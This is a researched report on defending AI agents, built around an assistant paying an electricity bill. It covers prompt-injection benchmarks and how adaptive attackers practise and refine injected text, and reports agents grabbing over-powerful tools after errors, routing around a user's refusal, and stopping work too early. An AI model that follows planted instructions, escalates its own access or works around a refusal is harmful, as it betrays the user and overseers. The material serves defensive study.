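Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, published in August 2025, gives some early figures. The company ran 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, on its browser extension in a mode where Claude acted without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them. Willison, a programmer who follows these attacks closely, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The pilot could not have paid Mara's bill because Anthropic had blocked it from financial sites.

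In August 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack in the original test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards, and retired the test as too easy. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Without extra safeguards, those attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5. Anthropic then added probes that scan incoming content and a classifier that checks each action before it runs. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. These rates exclude cases where the agent never came across the planted text.

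Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, all of them cases where a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as financial fraud or the loss of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's approvals. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, the comparable mode of its coding agent Codex, 5.83% succeeded. Without those checks, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this test, most of the difference between the two makers came from the models rather than the checks.

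Anthropic commissioned the test, which is a reason for some caution, though it did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for it. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

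Zero successes in 720 attempts is also compatible with a success rate above zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. But the attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, the test would amount to 72 trials, and a true rate of about 4% could produce no successes equally often.

### Attackers who adapt

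A fixed test uses the same attacks whatever the agent does, but a real attacker can see what failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) set out a general method for such adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person proposes an attack, observes the result and revises. The researchers used reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teamers to attack twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

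In October 2026, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to browsing. They gave each of seven models 1,024 tasks on pages containing injections, most of them found on live sites. If the original text failed, language models rewrote it based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the rounded percentage of tasks on which an attack succeeded. The last two columns separate adapted attacks that only had to distort the agent's answer from those that had to change something, such as a file or a message.

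| Model | Original text | After adapting | Distorting an answer | Changing something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 31 | 41 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 81 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 79 | 86 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 93 | 97 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 94 | 98 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95 | 97 | 90 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95 | 97 | 91 |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe if one only replays the original text. After adaptation, attacks that change something succeed more than three times as often against Kimi K2 as against GPT-5.5. A payment to a false payee is an attack of that kind, so the last column is the closest to Mara's case. The column for answers also matters to her, because if the assistant only looks up the supplier's account number and she makes the payment herself, a false answer is enough to misdirect it.

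An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, set up a fake inbox and practise there, then send Mara only the version that worked. This avoids sending her 64 emails, which she or her mail provider would probably notice. Practising on a different model from the one her assistant uses may help much less, as the Claude results from Trajectory Labs suggest.

These figures don't carry over directly to finished products. Chen and colleagues ran the models in a closed test environment, without the layers of checks that a company such as Anthropic puts around its browser agent. The adaptive test also left out GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models in the paper.

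The researchers asked models to classify pages as safe or attacked, and separately had the same models carry out tasks on those pages. Across fifteen models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the classification task. Many of these failures to separate instructions from content therefore can't be put down to an inability to recognise the attack.

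### Have better models solved the problem?

Some observers think the problem may be largely over. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* argued this when Opus 5 came out, citing tests in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode switched on. The improvement over the 2025 pilot is real, and any one email poses only a small risk to someone using that product with its safeguards on. That risk may well be smaller than the risk that Mara would believe the same email herself, though this is only a guess, since the tests above didn't measure people.

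But a low attack success rate can soon become outdated. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with its latest safeguards against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded. On a harder test in August 2026, the same model with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and its grading, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the new grading produces fewer false alarms, which should have lowered the rate, so better attacks are the most likely explanation for the increase. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to disappear completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

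Mara's risk also depends on which assistant she uses. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models tested, and attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). Claude Haiku 4.5 also held the rate to 8.4%, but it completed only 52.6% of its tasks under attack, down from 75.0%, so an assistant that resists the attack may still fail to pay the supplier.

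The same model can do well in one setting and badly in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

At Black Hat in August 2026, Zenity presented more than 20 security issues in released browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. In one, instructions on a web page led OpenAI's Atlas browser to message every contact in the user's logged-in WhatsApp account. Press accounts disagree about which product did best. Gulf News says Atlas had the most robust protections, while SC Media thought only Chrome with Gemini did well, and reported that only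 Google had fixed every issue Zenity sent it.

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can still be likely to succeed over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strongest attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the first attempt 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The formula overstates the danger, especially over many attempts, because the attempts are evidently not independent. An agent that resists one version of an attack is presumably more likely to resist the next.

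An attacker who doesn't care whose money it is can spread the attempts over many people instead. In the Gray Swan test, 0.2% of first attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If a false notice reached 100,000 people whose assistants were about to pay a bill, and worked at this rate, an average of 200 assistants would pay the attacker. An actual mailing would probably do worse, since spam filters would catch some copies and the assistant's maker could respond after the first complaints. How much each success is worth depends on what the assistant may do. An assistant with permission for one payment of up to €100 can lose Mara at most that amount, but one using her ordinary banking session, which allows transfers of €5,000 a day, can lose her €5,000 in a day.

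## How much permission a task needs

Limiting Mara's assistant to one payment of up to €100 applies a rule called least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this rule, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

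An agent's permissions can be too wide at several levels. The coarsest is the list of tools that its software shows to the model. Leaving the payment tool off the list keeps the model from calling it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that common agent frameworks, by default, treat a tool's presence on the list as authorization to use it. The next level is the operation, such as starting or cancelling a payment, followed by the operation's arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary OAuth scope covers the operation "transfer" but not the amount or the recipient. Permissions can also limit how long access lasts and which data come back, since the agent needs confirmation of a payment but not the account balance.

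If all goes smoothly, Mara's task needs very little of what her open sessions allow:

| Account | What the task needs today | What her session allows |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier | Read the open bill; download the receipt | Also change the tariff, address or payment details, or end the contract |
| Bank | One payment of €84.20 to the supplier's account; a confirmation | Payments of up to €5,000 a day to anyone; all past transactions |
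| Mail | Send one message, with the receipt, to the accountant | Read, delete or send any message; open password-reset links |

The assistant doesn't need to read Mara's mail. Without that permission, it would never see the false notice in her inbox, so that attack would fail regardless of how the model would have interpreted the notice.

### Permissions depend on the plan

The table applies only if the supplier's website works. If the site is down and the assistant has to look for the bill in Mara's mail, the smallest sufficient set of permissions changes after she has made her request.

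Zhou and Zhang formalize the problem. Let Π(*g*) be the plans that achieve goal *g* well enough, *A*(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and *G* the permissions the user has already granted. The agent should look for a plan π in Π(*g*) with *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. It should propose a wider grant, negotiate a lesser result or ask for clarification only if it finds no such plan. If Mara has granted only the permissions in the middle column of the table, the assistant can follow the plan that uses the supplier's website, but the plan that searches her mail needs permission she hasn't granted. When the website is down, no plan meets the condition, and the assistant should go back to her.

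On this view, least privilege starts with choosing the plan, because trimming permissions doesn't fix a bad plan. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a report that an agent can prepare either locally from approved records or by sending a broader dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission for using the service, even though the task can be done without them.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published descriptions of 517 programming interfaces, which list the scopes that authorise each method. Where a method lists several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Two permissions can each be sufficient and minimal although neither contains the other. Microsoft grades its permissions by privilege level, but it can give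 both the same grade. Mara's assistant might face a similar choice if it had to confirm the supplier's account number, which it could find in her old emails or in her past bank transactions. Mara would have to decide whether her correspondence or her finances are more private, because that can't be calculated from the scopes.

### Fixed scopes and the GitHub token

Most services offer a fixed list of permission scopes, which their developers wrote without knowing what any particular user would ask for. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The user logs the assistant in with a classic personal access token that has the full "repo" scope, which gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository open to the user. Summarizing the open issues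 in one repository requires only two read-only tools in that repository.

In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent with excess permission into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. One of GitHub's fine-grained tokens, limited to reading the public repository, would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that might involve another repository. The narrow token wouldn't allow either, and users who have run into this a few times tend to choose the broad token.

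Parkinson and colleagues cite figures suggesting that broad permissions are normal. One vendor found that identities in its customers' cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and another study judged 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows to be over-privileged. These figures mostly concern conventional software, whose needs are easier to predict than an agent's.

More scopes would help only up to a point. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bank cannot offer a separate scope for every combination of payee and amount, and that a scope such as "transfer up to 500" still permits a payment of 499 when the user asked for 100. Some amounts also depend on information the agent has yet to fetch, so no scope written in advance can express an amount such as "a quarter of my credit card balance".

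### Naming the payee and the amount

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, standardised a more exact kind of request, usually cited as RFC 9396. Instead of a scope, or alongside one, the software sends a structured description of what it wants to do. For Mara's payment it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
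  "locations": ["https://payments.bank.example"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "84.20" },
  "creditorName": "Electricity supplier",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the supplier's account number)" }
}
```

The bank's authorization server uses these details to ask Mara for her consent. If she agrees, it issues a token tied to those details, and the payment interface checks the request against them. The interface refuses the request if the assistant drops the decimal point and asks for €8,420, or if it swaps in another account after Mara has agreed. The bank can also let her fill in details the assistant left open, such as which of her accounts to pay from.

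The standard defines the overall structure of a request but leaves most of the contents to each service. A server must reject a request that has an unknown type or field or is missing a required one, so an assistant that uses one bank's format at another bank may get an error. A draft extension, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), would have services publish their formats in machine-readable form and, when they refuse a request, return the details the software should have requested. A later draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (2026), includes an example of a payment service returning these details with a refusal.

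Developers can also grant more than they meant to, because a request covers every combination of the values it lists. Requesting the actions "read" and "write" on the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers both actions on both types. Software that needs only to read contacts and write photos must send two objects. Lodderstedt and colleagues add that there is no standard way to determine whether one request covers more than another, because that depends on what each service means by its fields. None of the standard's common fields limits the number of uses, so the bank has to refuse a second payment of €84.20 with the same token.

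This method relies on the bank to enforce the payment details and on Mara to read them. It gives no protection if the account number was wrong from the start. An assistant that copied the number from the false notice would show her the right amount, the supplier's name and a stranger's account number, and the bank would enforce those details once she approved them.

Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known when the user consents, and that a task with many steps turns into a series of confirmations. This matters little for Mara's bill, which is one payment of a known amount. It would matter more if she asked the assistant to go through a month of invoices while she slept.

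### Permissions worked out from the request

Mara has already said what she wants, so a system could derive the permissions from her words. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes a framework for this called Conseca, which generates a security policy for each purpose when it is needed, in a form that a person can verify. The policies are specific to a purpose because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the context. Deleting an email is fine when the user wants to clear out rubbish, but perhaps not when the message is important or the mailbox belongs to an employer. Conseca derives its policies only from context that someone has designated as trusted. Mara's request and her address book might qualify, but her inbox would not, so the false notice could not influence the policy.

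Conseca depends on that designation and on the quality of the policy. A policy that omits the receipt would block a step that Mara asked for, and one that permits "payments to suppliers" might let the false payee through. Models may not write tight permissions reliably. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models choose the smallest set of permissions sufficient for a plan. Proprietary models reached 70–83% of the optimum and open models 20–34%. The study did not test Conseca, and newer models would probably do better.

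Sharma and colleagues give the model a smaller role in their own system, PAuth. Suppose Mara asks her assistant to pay whatever her open electricity bill comes to, and both the bank and the supplier support PAuth:

1. Mara signs the text of her request, and the assistant's software sends it to the services involved.
2. A language model at the bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails or web pages.
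3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that concerns the bank, which the paper names a slice. Here the slice is one payment to the supplier's account, of the amount that the supplier gives for the open bill.
4. The assistant fetches the bill. The supplier returns the figure 84.20 in a signed "envelope" that also records where the figure came from.
5. The assistant asks the bank to pay and passes on the envelope. The bank checks the signature, compares the request with its slice and pays.

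A request for €84.21, or for €84.20 to anyone else, does not match the slice, so the bank asks Mara about it. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the assistant, because the assistant can't forge the supplier's signature.

Tests of PAuth covered 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, and 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls, meaning that it would have asked the user about each one. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run without asking. The other 29 had vague or indirect wording, such as an instruction to follow the contents of a file, and also ran without questions once they were rewritten to be explicit. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per service, depending on the model.

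The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than the translation results, because a program that compares values exactly will reject altered values as long as the translation was right. The main model, GPT-4.1, translated all 100 explicit tasks correctly, and three other models made no mistakes on the subsets they received. However, the researchers describe their tasks as favourable, and real requests are often closer to the 29 that leave out a detail. For those, PAuth lets the assistant look up the missing detail, then propose a new wording that highlights it for the user to confirm. If Mara's assistant looks up the account number in her mail, it may highlight the stranger's number, and if she confirms it, PAuth will allow a payment to the stranger. PAuth explicitly relies on the user to review each task carefully.

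It also requires each service to report its own data truthfully and run a competent model. It lets every service involved see the text of the request, so Mara's bank would learn that she is sending the receipt to her accountant.

People can avoid the translation step by writing the permissions for each task themselves. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) did this to compare broad tokens with task-scoped ones. A reviewed file listed the allowed actions and resources for each task, and the model could not add to it. A company with a few recurring tasks could do the same, but someone with a single electricity bill to pay is unlikely to write and review a file for it.

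### Permissions worked out from a plan

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues propose, waits until the agent has a plan. It needs no new standards from the services, because it works with their existing scopes. From a service's public documentation it first learns which methods each scope allows. If everything that one scope allows is also allowed by another, MiniScope ranks the first below the second. The agent then submits its plan as a list of calls, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. It minimises

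Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*),

where *x*(*v*) is 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not, on condition that at least one selected scope authorises each call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it opens. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best total, because many methods have several possible scopes. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods.

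If the plan needs more permissions than the user has granted, MiniScope asks the user for them. It then checks every call against the granted scopes and adds the real credentials itself, so the agent never holds them. Zhu and colleagues tested it on requests that a language model had invented for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It slowed the agent by at most 7%. The same method revealed six existing connectors, the links between AI assistants and outside services, that held more permission than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate at which MiniScope had to ask for confirmation ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. The users were simulated too, so these figures don't show how real people would answer.

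MiniScope treats both the model and its plan as untrusted. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now requires full access to the mailbox, so the user receives a request for much more access than a reply should need. But MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within a granted scope. If Mara's bank has one scope for payments, paying the stranger requires the same permission as paying the supplier.

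### Should an agent have everything its user has?

All these methods take effort, and the browser extensions already on sale skip them and let the agent inherit the user's sessions. There is a reasonable case for this. Mara has nothing to configure, and the bank already enforces the limits that apply to her. Her assistant can handle surprises, such as a supplier moving its bills to a new site, without stopping to ask. Many websites don't offer software any narrower access than the user's own login. People also give human assistants broad authority and rely on their judgement.

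Much of the argument depends on that analogy, which holds only if the agent uses no more of its authority than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, to test whether agents show this restraint. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard tools, and three have far more power than necessary. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system or overwrite the company's database directly. Six of the eleven models in the original study chose or moved to an over-powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios.

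Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the scenarios on eight models. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, and a repeated call succeeded. In one condition, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, they told the model to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the standard ones. The last two give the percentage it completed without using a powerful tool.

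| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no help | Completed safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
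| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools on any model, so the privilege labels' effect did not come merely from adding text. But on most models, privilege labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with neither the labels nor the instruction tried one standard tool, got an error and then used a powerful one. With the labels, it tried each of the three standard tools once and then used the same powerful tool. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

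Errors caused most of the powerful tool use, at least in the two small Qwen3 models. When the scenarios were also run without errors, these models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too cautious. It usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks without help. None of these models is among the newest, and every scenario contained temptations that Mara's errand may not. Still, it is ordinary for a bank's website to time out, and an agent with all of Mara's rights has many powerful alternatives to try next.

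There are reasons for a lower limit besides careless models. Mara's bank set her €5,000 daily limit for a customer who makes her own payments, but her assistant reads text from strangers while it works. Some actions are also much harder to undo than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email or deleting a database, require stricter limits than reversible ones.

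The proposal for elastic least privilege aims to keep the flexibility of inheritance under such a ceiling. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, for a limited time, within an envelope set by its owner. Each loan draws on a budget that slowly refills. Writing uses three times as much of the budget as reading, and administrative access uses nine times as much. A ceiling above the envelope restricts combinations. In the proposal's example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. If one of the three is present, every loan uses 1.5 times the basic amount, and if two are present, it uses three times the basic amount. The system refuses a request that would add the third.

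Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the elastic scheme by simulating the GitHub assistant, and they say the simulation is not an empirical result. An agent that reads the code first and borrows write access only when it is ready to fix the build uses 93 units of its budget and has write access for 6 minutes. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. In a simulated attack, the agent gains read access to eight private repositories but has too little budget left for a ninth, and the ceiling blocks the request that would have published their contents.

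If the assistant looks for the bill in Mara's mail, it reads untrusted text, sees private information, and then sends money and an email to outside recipients. A strict ceiling on combining these actions would forbid the errand she asked for. The paper acknowledges that some legitimate work will need an exception approved by the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the information before a separate session uses it.

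Limiting individual operations would suit personal accounts better. Paying a bill never requires the assistant to change Mara's password, raise her transfer limit, set up mail forwarding or give another program access to her account. Blocking these operations by default would barely inconvenience her, and would remove several ways that one bad payment could lead to the loss of her account. On the rare occasions when she wants help with her password, she can grant that permission for that task. Full inheritance of her permissions is defensible as a stopgap on sites that offer nothing else, but its convenience comes mostly from permissions she could grant for an hour.

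### Starting with read-only access

Read-only access is a natural starting point, because an agent often has to look around before it can tell what other access it needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising this limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request. Mara's assistant could find the bill, confirm the amount and choose a plan before it had permission to pay. In MiniScope's email reply example, the agent also starts with read-only access to the mailbox, so the planted instruction to delete a message leads to a visible permission request.

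Read access can also cause harm. In the GitHub attack, the damage came from private code that the agent could read. The elastic scheme gives reading a low basic cost but counts the sensitivity of the data separately, and keeps counting it after the permission expires because the data stays in the agent's context. An agent with read-only access to Mara's accounts can still leak what it finds if it can open any web address, since it can put the information in the address. A useful read-only mode therefore also has to restrict where the agent can send requests. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach hints about a tool's effects, but these restrict the agent only if another component acts on them.

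Software can get further through many errands without doing anything irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible. Mara's assistant could read the bill, fill in the payment form and draft the message to her accountant. Only submitting the payment and sending the message would need stronger permission. If the assistant had separate tokens for reading, drafting and sending, the services could enforce that limit themselves. Her browser's cookies allow all three, so if the assistant used those, its own software would have to stop it before the last click.

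## What a user's approval authorises

Suppose Mara's assistant has filled in the payment form and stops before the last click. A box on her screen reads "Allow the assistant to continue?" and she presses yes. She may have agreed to that one click, to the payment and the email together, or to anything the assistant does until she closes the laptop. Because the wording is ambiguous, the assistant's software has to apply one interpretation.

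A user's yes can cover anything from a general rule to a single payment:

| Kind of approval | What Mara says yes to | What the assistant can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | "Pay my electricity bills, up to €100 a month" | When to pay, how much and to which account, within the limit |
| Plan | "Find the bill, pay it and send the receipt to my accountant" | The amount and the account number, which it has yet to find |
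| One action | "Submit the payment form" | What the form contains, if the contents can change before the click |
| Exact transaction | "Pay €84.20, once, from my current account to this account number" | Nothing about the payment |

All four kinds of approval are useful. A standing permission suits a bill that arrives every month, and Mara can approve a plan before anyone knows the amount. Problems arise when software treats a narrow approval as a wider one, for example by assuming that Mara's approval of twelve individual payments also covers a thirteenth. Some coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, separate a one-off approval from one that lasts for the session or longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against inferring a lasting approval from one-off approvals, because repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

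### When an approval counts

A better box would show Mara the supplier's name and account number, the amount of €84.20 and the account the money will leave. Her approval protects her only if she sees the real effect of the action, she can refuse it, and the bank carries out the action she saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) puts much of this into one criterion, that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and it commits to exactly the action that follows.

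Whether Mara sees the real effect depends on who writes the text in the box. If the assistant writes it and has been fooled by a stranger's email, it will describe the payment as "electricity bill, €84.20". Kodathala and colleagues had 15 current language models approve or refuse actions based on either such a description or a card that separate, trusted software builds from the action itself. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. In one case, the description of an email left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email from the description and refused it from the card. With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The result shows that the card contained the necessary information, but no people took part, so it doesn't show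 whether Mara would use that information.

Even an accurate card can omit a fact the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, if the assistant has copied the account number from the false notice, a line such as "you have never paid this account before" would help Mara more than another request to check carefully.

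*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents generally look for another route after a refusal. If Mara refuses the bank payment and the assistant then pays with a card stored on the supplier's site, the supplier still gets the money she refused to send. A refusal should therefore cover the effect, whichever tool produces it. The agent may also ask again. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks that run agents. They could measure whether seven of them limited how many requests an agent could make in one run, and none did. Their own design did set limits, but in simulations a flood of requests still got through 45% to 60% of the time.

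Some systems give the user a third choice, which is to change the details of an action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a mode of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that allows this. Mara could use it to pay from her savings account instead, without making the assistant start over.

The remaining condition is that the action that runs is the one the user approved. European rules require something similar for remote payments. The code a customer enters to confirm a payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. Agent software often lacks such a link. In four of the eight frameworks where Kodathala and colleagues could measure this, the action could change after the user had approved it. The weakness is older than agents. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn,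 Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells a remedy, mentions staff approving a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file their company later sends to the bank.

An approval can also become outdated. Suppose Mara approves the payment at 14:00, but the bank's site is down. She pays by hand at 18:00, and the assistant, which still has her approval, tries again at 20:00 and succeeds. The payee and amount match what she approved, but the supplier has now been paid twice, for a total of €168.40. A payment approval therefore needs an expiry time and a limit of one use, and the software should check that the bill is still unpaid before it acts.

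### Do people read what they approve?

In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied the screens that listed an app's permissions when someone installed it on an Android phone. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, few users paid attention to these screens or understood them, and agents' approval requests will probably have the same problem. An agent may request approval many times in an afternoon, whereas the Android screens appeared once for each app.

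User reports suggest that the problem has carried over to agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, usually to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show the code inside the script.

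The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to explain a change to Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, does most of this reviewing by judging each action. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user.

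The experiment used 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. They worked in a prepared test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that it let through.

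By those figures, 110 commands got past both the tester and the classifier. A tired human adds little as a second check, since requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may arise because people who click quickly see more prompts.

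The study is a weak guide to Mara's behaviour for several reasons. The testers had no code or money of their own at stake, and a person paid to finish a coding task has a reason to keep approving commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, displayed as it would be in one company's product. The company that ran the comparison also built the classifier, and may have tuned it on similar commands. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the same study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The 13.6% result still doesn't reflect well on human review, but it is a poor estimate of how often Mara would notice a wrong account number on a payment from her own bank.

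Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with users approving prompts out of habit, but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language, which may make people read them. But people can also have better reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone.

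Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a situation closer to Mara's errand. The study had 113 participants who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had flagged. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

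| | Approve each action | Model flags actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
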